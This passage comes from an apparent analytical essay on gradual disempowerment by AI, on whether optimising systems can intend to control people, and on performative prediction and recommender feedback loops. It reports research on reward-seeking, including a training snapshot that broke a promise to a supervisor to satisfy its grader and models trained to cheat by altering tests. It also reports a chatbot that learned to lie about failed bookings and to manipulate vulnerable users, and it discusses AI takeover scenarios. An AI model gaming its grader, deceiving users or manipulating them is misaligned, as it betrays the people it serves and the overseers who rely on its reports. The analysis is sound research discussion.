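Agenda control, the remaining route, requires no change to the board. Suppose the same five members can ban platforms from showing work histories, give workers a right of appeal, or do nothing. Two members prefer the ban, then appeals, then doing nothing. A third also wants the ban most, but prefers doing nothing to appeals, which they consider a waste of money. The other two most want to do nothing, and like the ban least. The ban would beat either alternative by three votes to two. However, the board uses software to draw up its shortlist, and the software has learned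 to drop proposals that attract long legal objections. The members see only the other two options, and doing nothing wins by three votes to two.

An auditor who counted votes would find the same ten coalitions as before, even though passing the ban now takes three members and the software. The software therefore has a veto, although it cannot pass anything by itself. If the auditor applies the model to a real board, her result will depend on whom she counts as taking part and which options she thinks were available. The missing options may be hard to find. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the model, Boudreaux points out that people would not know about the options AI had excluded.

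The model's main formal result is that the erosion of agency has an end state, in which one minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. The board with only its chair left has reached this state. But so has a board of five that requires unanimity, because its only decisive coalition is the whole board. So it matters who is in the last coalition, as well as how many coalitions there are. In the interview, Boudreaux says that "the AIs are in control" in the end state. That is true if the last coalition consists of AI systems, but a dictator with obedient software would also meet the formal condition.

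Boudreaux gives several reasons why the end state would be hard to reverse. AI systems might not decide to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to take it back, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complicated. Only the first reason requires AI to have gained control, since a society could lose its skills and come to depend on its software without the software ruling anyone.

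To catch the trend early, Boudreaux would watch how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decisions AI handles. A falling override rate could be misleading, since people should override AI less often if its advice improves. The board could test itself by mixing a few deliberately bad recommendations with the real ones and seeing whether anyone objects.

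### Conflict and collective action

Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, include feedback that increases the risk but none that limits it. He thinks they all treat people as onlookers and give too little attention to conflict and collective action.

Part of Jedlička's objection is that people respond to what they expect as well as what has already happened. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, as Merton observed, and workers who expect AI to take their jobs can organise while they still have them. Whether AI caused a round of layoffs may matter less than whether the public blames it. Jedlička can imagine one bloc that earns its living from the AI industry opposing another that has lost work or autonomy because of it.

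People have often resisted new technology. The Luddites broke textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. More recently, opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike and tried to corrupt the data that companies use for training, and in 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI. Jedlička also doubts that the same loss of influence would spread everywhere, because he expects different political systems to produce different results. The European Union has stricter laws on AI and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls companies.

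Jedlička is right that an account of losing control has to include whatever normally restores it. In the heated room, the question is whether G falls to 0, and we can't answer it with a model that leaves out the heater. But his examples are less reassuring. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect on mechanisation. The writers won limits on how studios could use AI by refusing to write while the studios still needed scripts. If AI could write films that audiences liked just as much, a strike would do the studios little harm. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that a security force equipped with AI could contain a violent revolution.

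Resistance would probably work best while institutions still needed people, but many of the harms that would provoke it might not arrive until later. Jedlička's point about expectations is relevant because people can act on a forecast. Even successful resistance might not return control to people in general, because a government could use the unrest to take emergency powers and gain control itself.

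Similarly, a country can remain more cautious than others only if it can withstand the competitive disadvantage. The European Union can enforce its rules on companies that sell there, but its governments would come under pressure to relax them if European firms fell far behind. An early decision could help or do harm. Jedlička mentions the Gauge Act of 1846, by which Parliament settled a dispute between British railway companies over the width of their tracks. The example shows that politicians can redirect a technology, but that they should do it early, because changing the gauge of a large network is very expensive.

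### Time to respond

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they see a widening gap between its performance on tasks with easily checked results and its performance on open-ended tasks. They call for institutional reform and a more resilient society.

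If governing a city remains an open-ended task that AI does badly, the city will still need people, and the first step of Kulveit and colleagues' argument will not hold there. Slow adoption alone is a weaker objection, because their argument is about gradual change. A hospital might take ten years to trust an AI system with its budget and still end up just as dependent on it. The delay helps only if people use it to keep their ability to change course. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, and that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in areas such as the military and critical infrastructure.

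*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also asks why people could not deal with these problems as they emerge, and questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. If AI were aligned, meaning that it reliably did what people wanted, they could control their situation more effectively by handing decisions to it.

This seems right about some decisions. A patient who lets a surgeon operate has not lost control of her life, provided that she can refuse or choose another surgeon. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar distinction, counting humanity as permanently disempowered only if it has lost both its meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of regaining it. Delegation does not show this if people can still replace the AI or revise the arrangement.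 The paper treats the transfer of authority, the loss of agency and the loss of any way back as separate steps that each need their own argument. An office that lets AI sort its job applications has transferred some authority, but that is very little evidence that it could never take it back.

However, aligned AI might not prevent gradual disempowerment. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one participant said current technical plans were necessary but not sufficient. Another disagreed and pointed to corrigibility, which means accepting correction from people. But even if every robot at Hammer Co. were perfectly corrigible, the company would still have to buy them to keep up with its rival. Corrigible AI would help more if people also used it to work out where these separate choices were leading and to negotiate rules for everyone.

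### Who would be steering?

If the argument is sound, people would no longer be able to steer their societies, but this does not show that anyone or anything else would be steering them. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* lists people enforcing their will on others separately from humanity as a whole losing the ability to steer. People discussing the risk often treat the two as the same.

One commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* gave about a 40 per cent chance to an outcome in the region of gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power and the loss of democracy. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that gradual disempowerment is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. These estimates may conflict less than they seem, because the commenter's 40 per cent includes futures in which a few people end up in charge.

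The town with the data centre could be heading for a future like that. Its people have lost influence over the council, but the company's owners have gained some, and Lukes would say the owners have power if they could act otherwise. For nobody to gain control, competition would have to constrain the owners too, so that any owner who put the town's interests ahead of profit soon lost the business to someone who didn't.

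In that case one might say that competition was steering. Critch's robust process does seem to recover from disturbances. Suppose a government bans robots from hammer factories, and production moves abroad. The government then bans imported hammers, and firms bring in machines that the law does not classify as robots. Automation returns each time, but as in the ranking town, it may be a by-product of something else, here the search for the cheapest way to make hammers.

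The tax on AI use that *Position* supports could help test this. If the tax made people cheaper than robots and firms hired people again, competition would at most have been pushing firms towards low costs. If firms kept the robots anyway, or spent more on fighting the tax than they could hope to save, cost would no longer explain their behaviour, and an investigator would have good reason to ask who wanted people out of the factories.

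## Whether an optimising system has intentions

An intention to control people need not belong to a human. If the ranking system in the hypothetical town intends to keep workers in their jobs, then it is acting in order to control them, and the town is not a case of control without intent, even if no person there had any such aim. Whether software can intend anything depends on what an intention is, and the main tests for intention give different results for some systems.

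### Dennett's test

Dennett held that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if treating it as having them predicts its behaviour well. He called treating a system this way taking the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess program cannot follow its calculations, but she can predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows which of her pieces are undefended. Christian List's *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025) quotes Dennett's requirement that a system be "usefully and voluminously predictable" from this stance.

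An employer in the ranking town could take this stance towards the ranking system. If she assumes that it wants contracts completed and that it believes people who have quit before are less likely to complete them, she will correctly expect it to rank a worker lower after he quits. If she assumed instead that it wanted workers to stay where they are, she would expect the penalty for quitting to survive a switch to one-month contracts, but it would fade. By Dennett's test, the system intends to get contracts completed but does not intend to hold workers in place.

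Critics often complain that the test is too easy to pass. Treating a thermostat as wanting the room to be at 20 degrees is useful, and Dennett accepted that even thermostats have beliefs in a very thin sense. A whole town might also pass. Suppose firms in the employers' town find a new obstacle to quitting each time the council bans the last one. An observer who treats the town as wanting workers to stay will predict these new obstacles well, although no firm has that aim.

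List defends much of Dennett's approach, but says that many people will find it too interpretivist, because it seems to make agency depend on the observer. He asks instead whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as an agent. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) draws on his work to define an intentional agent as one that has states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. This definition seems to exclude the employers' town, where nothing represents the quitting rate or encodes a preferred figure. It is still not very demanding. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) points out that List and Pettit's standard example of an agent is a simple robot, and that many AI systems would qualify immediately.

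### Would it have acted differently?

Other definitions depend on what the agent would have done if its act had not served the outcome. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) start from the idea that someone intends an outcome if they would not have acted had the act made no difference to that outcome.

The simple definition fails when an act has two aims. Suppose Louis plants a bomb to kill both his cousin Rufus and Rufus's lunch companion, Sibella, and either death would be reason enough. He would still have planted it if one of them had been wearing a bomb-proof vest, so the definition implies that he intended neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that together explain the act.

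Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, adapt this definition to machine learning. In simplified form, a system that chooses policy a intends a set of outcomes Y if there is some alternative policy b for which

expected score of a ≤ expected score of b, with Y fixed as it would be under a

and no smaller set of outcomes meets this condition. In other words, if the system could have had Y anyway, it would have had no reason to prefer a. The expectations are the system's own, so the result depends on what it takes the effects of its actions to be.

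In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If the insurer had been going to pay anyway, he would have left the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If the car had been going to burn anyway, he would still have lit the fire, so its destruction was a side effect. (Some legal definitions count a nearly certain side effect like this as indirectly intended. Ward and colleagues leave it out.)

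Now suppose the job platform's ranking system can predict how workers will react to its rankings. It can give past quitters a mild penalty that reflects how much less reliable they are, or a harsh one that pushes them to the bottom. With the mild penalty, it predicts that workers will complete 880 of every thousand contracts. The harsh penalty passes over some good workers, which loses 10 completions, but it frightens others into staying, which adds 30. The system therefore chooses the harsh penalty, with a predicted total of 900. If the frightened workers had been certain to stay anyway, the mild penalty would have led to 910 completions, and the system would have chosen it instead. The system chose the harsh penalty because of its effect on whether workers stay, so it intends to keep them in their jobs.

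A simpler ranking system might only predict how likely each worker is to complete a contract. It predicts 850 completions with no penalty and 880 with the mild one, because past quitters are less reliable. Both figures would be the same if other workers were guaranteed to stay, since the system does not estimate how they react to the penalty. It therefore does not intend to keep them in place. As a side effect, they may still notice the penalty and stay, which may push completions above 880 and raise the score.

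The answer also depends on which alternative we compare the chosen policy with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe someone who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative was not working, but only to impress her if the alternative was another job at the same pay that would have pleased his parents. Similarly, if we compare the harsh penalty with no penalty, the system also intends to supply employers with more reliable workers. It intends to keep workers in place on either comparison, but in a less clear-cut case that could depend on which alternative we choose.

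### What designers ask for and what systems learn

The platform's engineers scored the system on completed contracts, but the trained system may not have completing contracts as its aim, because systems with different aims can behave the same way during training.

In CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin, researchers trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they later put the coin directly in front of the program, it ignored the coin and kept running to the end. Ward and colleagues conclude that the program had not intended to get the coin, because guaranteeing it the coin did not change what it did. A program trained with coins in many different places did change course when guaranteed the coin, so by the same test it did intend to get it.

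An investigator can use this version of the test without knowing what a system expects, by fixing an outcome and seeing whether the system's behaviour changes. In the ranking town, the council might pay a bonus large enough to keep workers in their jobs regardless of the rankings. If past quitters remained less reliable, the simple system would keep its mild penalty. The system that had been frightening workers into staying would reduce its harsh penalty to the same mild level, because the bonus would already keep them in their jobs.

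A simple system that the company retrains every month is a less clear case. Suppose small random changes make the penalty harsher, more workers stay because they are afraid, completions rise, and training reinforces the change. Nothing in the model represents the workers' fear. But if the council introduced its bonus, a harsher penalty would no longer raise completions, and retraining would gradually relax it. The retraining process passes the behavioural test for intending to keep workers in place, although the model fails the test based on expectations.

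Ward and colleagues prove that their two tests agree if a system finds the best policy after any change to its environment and switches policy only when doing so raises its score. They acknowledge that a very broad range of systems could count as having intentions under the behavioural test. A thermostat would pass, since its heater stays off if something else keeps the room warm. It seems more accurate to say that the retraining process steers workers without intending to.

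Changing one outcome without changing anything else can also be difficult. When a user who feared a heart attack asked GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, about chewing aspirin, it told the user to get emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was coming, it recommended the aspirin. This suggests that it had intended to get the user to seek help. But GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. This is likely because naming the explosive in English made the model recognise the danger, or give it more weight. The reasoning from the aspirin case would instead imply that GPT-4 first translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives.

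### An aim that nobody chose

In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to get round this problem by changing a model's beliefs before testing it. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, examines whether models learn to please their grader, the automated process that scores their answers, at the expense of what users or developers want. Ordinary tests cannot show this if the grader rewards what people want, because a model that is pleasing the grader will then behave like one that is doing as people ask.

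The researchers trained two copies of each model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded a certain coding style and an OpenAI leadership that preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The two preferences had to conflict because a model that knew only the grader's preference might infer that people shared it. The "grader gap" is how often the first copy used the style minus how often the second did.

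They applied this method to four snapshots from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during the run. The results changed much less when the documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved.

Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports how often two of the snapshots broke the promise.

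| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the late snapshot's reasoning included both that leadership treated any broken promise as a failure and that the grader would fail the snapshot if the tests did not pass. The snapshot then made the promise and broke it.

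To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained other models to please a particular party. They could usually identify the right party, but had trouble with the model trained to please users. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that taught them to cheat on coding tasks by altering the tests. On one coding choice, the average grader gap rose from 33 points in the original version of one model to 86 in the trained version, but only from 2 to 15 in the other.

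The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run, and the trend was weaker on some tests than on others. The invented documents may also have changed more than the models' beliefs about graders. For instance, both sets made the early snapshot break fewer promises. But the late snapshot's beliefs about the grader strongly affected whether it lied, which is close to what the counterfactual definitions require. Nobody at OpenAI set out to make it seek a grader's approval. That aim is far from wanting to control a population, but it shows that a system's intentions can differ from its designers' intentions.

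### Companies and other artificial agents

Many people who doubt that software can intend anything still say that a company intends to raise its prices. The philosopher Peter French argued that a company's organisation chart and decision rules combine the intentions and acts of individuals into a corporate decision. In *Group agency and artificial intelligence*, List (2021) compares group agents such as companies with AI systems. Both are non-human and goal-directed, and both can affect the social world. He tentatively argues that AI systems, like companies, might under certain conditions qualify as responsible for what they do.

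A program may be able to have intentions even though its parts, unlike the people in a company, have none. List quotes a passage from Dennett that describes a person as roughly a hundred trillion cells, each of them a mindless mechanism. If mindless parts ruled out intentions, people would have none either. This is a good answer to the claim that software is too mechanical to intend anything, but it does not show that any particular program has intentions.

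The two kinds of agent can also overlap. If the platform company is a group agent and leaves decisions about ranking to its software, the software's aims may become part of what the company intends. The company might then intend to frighten workers into staying, even though none of its employees knows about it.

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of societal actor, alongside people, the state and enterprises, and designing checks and balances among all four. They call this a "functional, not ontological" claim, meaning that it rests on what the systems do, such as screening job applicants and deciding who gets a loan, rather than on what goes on inside them. It does not require AI to be conscious or to count as a person.

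This could be useful to a legislator who has to regulate AI before philosophers agree about it. But it cannot settle whether the control in the ranking town is intentional, since the software could affect workers in the same way whether or not it aimed to. Lukes's worry about "blaming the system" also applies, because a company that chose the score and could change it would have another actor to blame.

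### Norms and blame

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that systems built entirely around optimisation are instruments and can never be agents. For Sarma, an agent is something that norms can govern. This requires it to treat some boundaries as absolute, whatever the benefit of crossing them, and to be able to stop when it detects that it is about to cross one.

Sarma thinks that a language model trained on human feedback in the usual way can neither treat any value as non-negotiable nor stop because continuing would be wrong. Training combines accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else into a single score, so if accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will sacrifice it for 101 points of user satisfaction. Because the system always pursues the highest score, it stops only when stopping scores higher. Developers can train it to refuse harmful requests, but on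 Sarma's account this only raises the score for refusing, which is why a cleverly worded request can still get through.

The argument is weakest where it infers how a system works from how developers trained it. A language model does not normally calculate its training score before it produces each word, and training might leave it with a disposition to stop that no reward could outweigh. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, yet it produced some people who would not betray a friend whatever they were offered. Sarma accepts that people use optimisation without being wholly governed by it, and the same may be true of some trained models.

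Even if the argument succeeded, it would not show that optimisers lack intentions. Bob might be willing to burn anything for enough money, but he would still intend to collect the insurance. Sarma could reply that intending involves norms too, since it is irrational to intend an end and ignore the means. But a planning program can choose suitable means without having any boundary it would never cross.

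The argument is more relevant to blame. List has proposed that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers make it moral or someone agrees to take on liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous given the technical difficulties, and that there are other ways to check an AI system's quality. If Sarma is right, no optimiser could meet the requirement to be moral.

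Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also separate blame from intention. Their measure of blame depends on how much more likely an act made the outcome than an alternative would have, and on how burdensome that alternative was. A driver who runs someone over after drinking several beers is to blame, although he intended no harm. It is therefore possible that the platform's ranking system intends to keep workers in place, but that the proper targets of blame are its managers, who never intended it, rather than the system.

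### From a ranking model to a planning agent

Some researchers treat agency as a matter of degree. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe seven capacities that a system can have to different extents, including representing its surroundings, pursuing goals, planning and learning. A motion-sensitive light switch has very little agency. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks for dust has more, and an AI agent that makes its own plans has more still, although people usually set its final goal. Intention may also come in degrees. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, proposes an "intention quotient" to help investigators assign responsibility after an autonomous system causes unintended harm.

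The table applies the tests to three systems the job platform might use, to determine whether each intends to keep workers in their jobs.

| System | Dennett's test | Test based on the system's expectations | Behavioural test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that only predicts completed contracts | No | No | No |
| The same model with monthly retraining | Partly | Probably not | Yes, if fear among workers has shaped the penalty |
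| Agent that plans around workers' reactions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first model still passes Dennett's test for wanting completed contracts. Sarma would deny that any of the three models is an agent, as long as optimisation determines everything it does.

Suppose the company tells a planning agent to raise the number of completed contracts without saying how. The agent works out that frightened workers stay, tries several penalties and checks the quitting rate after each. The manager did the same in the manager's town, for much the same reason, so it is hard to see why only she should count as intending the result. If nobody at the company reads the agent's plans, the agent is the only one that intends to control the workers. The two simpler systems are better candidates for control without intent because they cannot represent how workers will react to them.

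## Whether an optimiser can steer people without aiming to

A ranking system affects workers even if it cannot represent how they react to it, and the next version learns from workers whom the last one has already changed. Machine learning researchers have studied this loop closely since about 2020, first with theorems and simulated users and more recently with experiments on real people.

### Predictions that change what they predict

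Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank judges that a loan applicant is likely to default and charges her a high interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay and default more likely. A prediction can also make its outcome less likely, as when a forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers onto other roads.

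The same paper works through the arithmetic for a biased coin, and that arithmetic also applies to the job platform. Suppose half the workers have quit a job before and half have not. At first the platform treats everyone alike, and 70 per cent of those who have never quit complete their contracts, compared with 30 per cent of those who have. The platform then scores each group by its chance of completing, and employers offer better contracts to workers with higher scores. A group's completion rate rises by two percentage points for every ten points its score is above 50, and falls by the same amount for every ten points below.

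The first scores are 70 and 30. Once employers act on them, completion moves to 74 and 26 per cent. When the company retrains the system on the new data, completion moves to 74.8 and 25.2 per cent, and after a few more rounds it settles at 75 and 25. Retraining now changes nothing, because the scores match the behaviour they produce. Perdomo and colleagues call a model in this state performatively stable. They prove that retraining will reach a stable point if, among other conditions, a small change in the model has only a small effect on people. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves a similar result for any learner with low regret, meaning one that does nearly as well over time as the best fixed model would have done.

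An auditor who compared the scores with what workers did would find the scores perfectly accurate, even though the platform had widened the gap between the groups by ten points. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that this problem is general by constructing predictors that shape people's behaviour and whose predictions no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes.

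A company that accounted for the effects of its scores would choose different ones. With scores of about 83 and 17, completion would be about 77 and 23 per cent, so each score would be wrong by nearly seven points. But the outcomes would be closer to certain, and the average squared error would fall from 0.1875 to about 0.183. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, describe this as the difference between learning and steering. A company that only learns fits its model to people as it finds them, while one that steers chooses its model partly for its effect on them. Learning is not always milder. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which retraining settles on the model that performs worst once its effects on people are counted.

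Retraining therefore influences workers without anyone aiming to influence them. To see whether it controls them, suppose the council starts paying for childcare, which helps past quitters most. If the platform treated everyone alike, completion rates would now be 60 and 40 per cent. A system that controlled completion would bring the rates back towards 75 and 25, but retraining takes them to 62.5 and 37.5. The council's scheme alone would have narrowed the gap by 20 points, and with retraining the gap narrows by 25. The heater described earlier reduced a disturbance to a twentieth of its size, whereas retraining makes the effect of the council's scheme a quarter larger.

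Self-fulfilling predictions generally amplify whatever happens to people. They can do a lot of harm, but they are poor candidates for control. Self-defeating forecasts, like the one about traffic, do reduce disturbances, but only in the way the bathtub does.

### Learners that gain by changing people

The loop could have a larger effect if the learner gained from the changes it caused. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, pointed out that a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score either by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. Developers often try to hide the second option from the system by training it only on its immediate results, and Krueger and colleagues tested whether that option stays hidden.

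In one test, a program repeatedly played a game against its own previous move. The selfish move always earned half a point more than the cooperative one in the current round, but cooperating added a full point to the next round. With ordinary training, the program learned to be selfish, because its reward counted only the current round. The researchers then added population-based training, in which many copies learn side by side and an outer procedure regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate. Copies that happened to cooperate did better in the following rounds, so the outer procedure kept them, even though no copy's reward counted future rounds.

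This is the kind of causal loop that Elster required, and it resembles his example of firms that prosper because of pricing rules their managers do not understand. The company in the ranking town could create such a loop by accident if it ran a slightly different ranking system in each of twenty districts and replaced the worst systems with copies of the best every year. Like monthly retraining, this could make the penalty for quitting harsher even though no model represented the workers' fear.

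Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender, in which showing people an article increased their interest in its topic and could make them more or less likely to return. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner and users' interests changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only in learners that were right more than 60 per cent of the time, which suggests that a weak system may look harmless until it improves. The researchers tried moving learners between groups of users so that none could benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in the simple game but not in the news recommender. The researchers built the drift in interests into the simulation, so the experiment shows that a training method can exploit such drift but not how much real readers' interests drift.

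Two years later, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared a short-sighted recommender, which tried to maximise engagement with the next item, with a far-sighted one, which tried to maximise it over the whole series of items. Their simulated users gradually adopted tastes that the recommender seemed likely to satisfy. Users with certain tastes also chose more predictably, which made them easier to please. The researchers measured engagement based on users' tastes at the time, and how much the same items would have appealed to their original tastes.

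| Recommender | Engagement by current tastes | Engagement by original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Far-sighted, with a penalty for changing tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The far-sighted recommender got the most engagement by moving users to tastes that were easy to satisfy, until it was showing them things they would once have slightly disliked. Nobody had asked it to change anyone's tastes. The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, but less far. Carroll and colleagues chose a set-up in which changing users' tastes would increase engagement, and they say the results might not carry over to real users.

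Later work replaced the recommender with a chatbot. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small language model that had already had safety training and trained it further to get a thumbs-up from simulated users. The model behaved well at first in nearly every setting, but within a few rounds of training it was telling users that failed bookings had succeeded and encouraging people who wanted to take drugs. In a version where only 2 per cent of users responded well to such encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and behaved normally with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no increase. Filtering out bad conversations during training helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation.

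Other language models simulated the users, so the 2 per cent is an assumption, not an estimate of how many people are vulnerable. The experiment does show that a score as ordinary as user approval can produce manipulation that its designers did not want. That manipulation would barely show up in an average taken over all users.

### Performative power

Simulations cannot show how far a real platform could change its users. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a way to measure this. A firm's performative power is the largest average change it could cause in a population by changing its system:

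P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

U is the population and F is the set of changes the firm could make. For each person u, z(u) is what that person does now, z_f(u) is what they would do after change f, and dist measures how far apart the two are. E averages over chance, Σ adds up the results for everyone, and dividing by |U| gives the average per person. The term "sup" selects the change with the largest effect.

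Suppose the ranking town has 1,000 workers, five of whom will quit this month. Let z be 1 for a worker who quits and 0 for one who stays, so the distance is 1 if a change to the ranking alters what a worker does and 0 if it does not. The company has four changes available, with these invented effects:

| Change to the ranking | Extra workers who quit | Quitters who stay instead | Total who quit | Average change |
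|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the penalty for quitting | 25 | 0 | 30 | 0.025 |
| Hide past quitters completely | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0.003 |
| Rank by distance from home | 35 | 5 | 35 | 0.040 |
| Put recent quitters first | 55 | 0 | 60 | 0.055 |

The last row gives the company's performative power over quitting, which is 0.055. Effects in opposite directions do not cancel out. For example, ranking by distance from home raises the total by 30 but changes what 40 people do, so it counts as 40.

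Hardt and colleagues point out that an investigator using the formula need not know the firm's objective function, how the firm pursues it, or whether it succeeds. The result would be 0.055 whether the managers wanted to trap workers or had never thought about them. This makes the measure useful when intent is hard to prove, but an investigator cannot use it to tell the manager's town from the ranking town.

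A high value also shows only what the company could do. The figure of 0.055 depends on a change the company has no reason to make, much as Pettit's employer has power over a worker he leaves alone. Because the formula compares the present with one alternative at a time, it does not measure what happens after a disturbance. A company that reshuffled its rankings at random every month could have a lot of performative power without steering anyone towards anything. Hardt and colleagues recommend using the measure to identify markets that deserve a closer look, and they distinguish power from harm.

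Performative power depends heavily on which changes count as available. If the company could make only the first two, its performative power would be 0.025. It also depends on competition. In one of the paper's models, two firms offer perfect substitutes and neither has any performative power. In another, firms share the population at random, so ten identical platforms in the town would have 0.0055 each. As the number of firms grows, the firms' own models approach a stable point like the one retraining reached in the earlier example. Past quitters could then be far behind everyone else on every platform, even though each platform had performative power close to zero and could do little about it. The measure captures power that a firm holds, but could entirely miss the kind of structural constraint Hayward describes.

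Any experiment gives a minimum for a firm's performative power, since the largest possible effect is at least as big as the one observed. Hardt and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study of search advertising, which found that moving an advert from the second position to the first added 0.0048 clicks per showing, an increase of about a fifth over the roughly 0.023 that adverts in the second position received. If one person's adverts do not affect what other people click on, the search company's performative power over clicks is at least 0.0048.

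### Changing what people see in their feeds

Many of the experiments on real people have been run on social media feeds. Around the 2020 US election, researchers changed what some users saw. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) lists the changes, which included showing posts in chronological order, removing posts that friends had reshared, and showing fewer posts from the user's own political side. According to the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025), reducing reshared posts had no effect on polarised opinions as measured by surveys.

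These results are evidence against the idea that a feed's ranking quickly changes its users' politics, but they don't rule out slower or wider effects. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* notes that recommendations may have influenced whom people follow, and a temporary change to the feed does not undo that. Users also affect one another. If one person's feed becomes calmer but her friends' feeds don't, she still hears from them about what made them angry.

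More recent experiments have found that the ranking of posts can affect polarisation. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes one that used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds without the platform's help. People became more hostile to the other party when the extension moved posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to that party up their feeds, and less hostile when it moved them down. The shift was about two points on a 100-point scale. In the paper's own controlled experiment, audiences became more polarised when a ranking was personalised and also rewarded engagement.

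*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ways of ranking posts on 9,386 adults, most of whom joined in August and September 2024. Its designers intended four of them to reduce polarisation and the fifth to improve people's knowledge of the news. Of ten outcomes chosen in advance, three showed statistically significant effects: polarisation, positive experiences on the platform, and time spent active there. The new rankings reduced polarisation, so the usual one had been keeping people more polarised than they needed to be, whether or not anyone at the platforms wanted that. This is unintended influence, but it is small, and the experiment did not test whether the usual ranking would restore the old level of polarisation after a disturbance.

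*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to testing a system's response. To reduce late-night viewing, a large short-video platform boosted videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. It did this between one and five in the morning for a randomly chosen group of users. During the campaign week, these users' late-night viewing rose by 14.75 per cent and their overall use of the platform by 2.18 per cent. Their use remained higher for several weeks afterwards.

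Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrities because it rarely showed them celebrity videos. When the campaign showed these users reminders featuring celebrities, they watched, which in effect trained the recommender to keep them up by showing them more related videos.

This is good evidence of influence that nobody intended, since the platform was aiming for the opposite and the reminders went to people at random. It is weaker evidence of control. Viewing rose while the campaign was still running, because people liked the videos. It did not fall and then recover, as one would expect if the recommender had counteracted an attempt to reduce viewing.

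A better test would remove something users enjoyed, such as football clips, and check whether the recommender found substitutes until viewing recovered. The researchers could then remove the substitutes too. Unlike a thermostat, a system that maximises engagement has no fixed level to return to, but it could still count as controlling viewing if it repeatedly brought viewing back to the highest level it could reach. The program that finds the square root of two recovers in the same way.

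### Persuasion by chatbots

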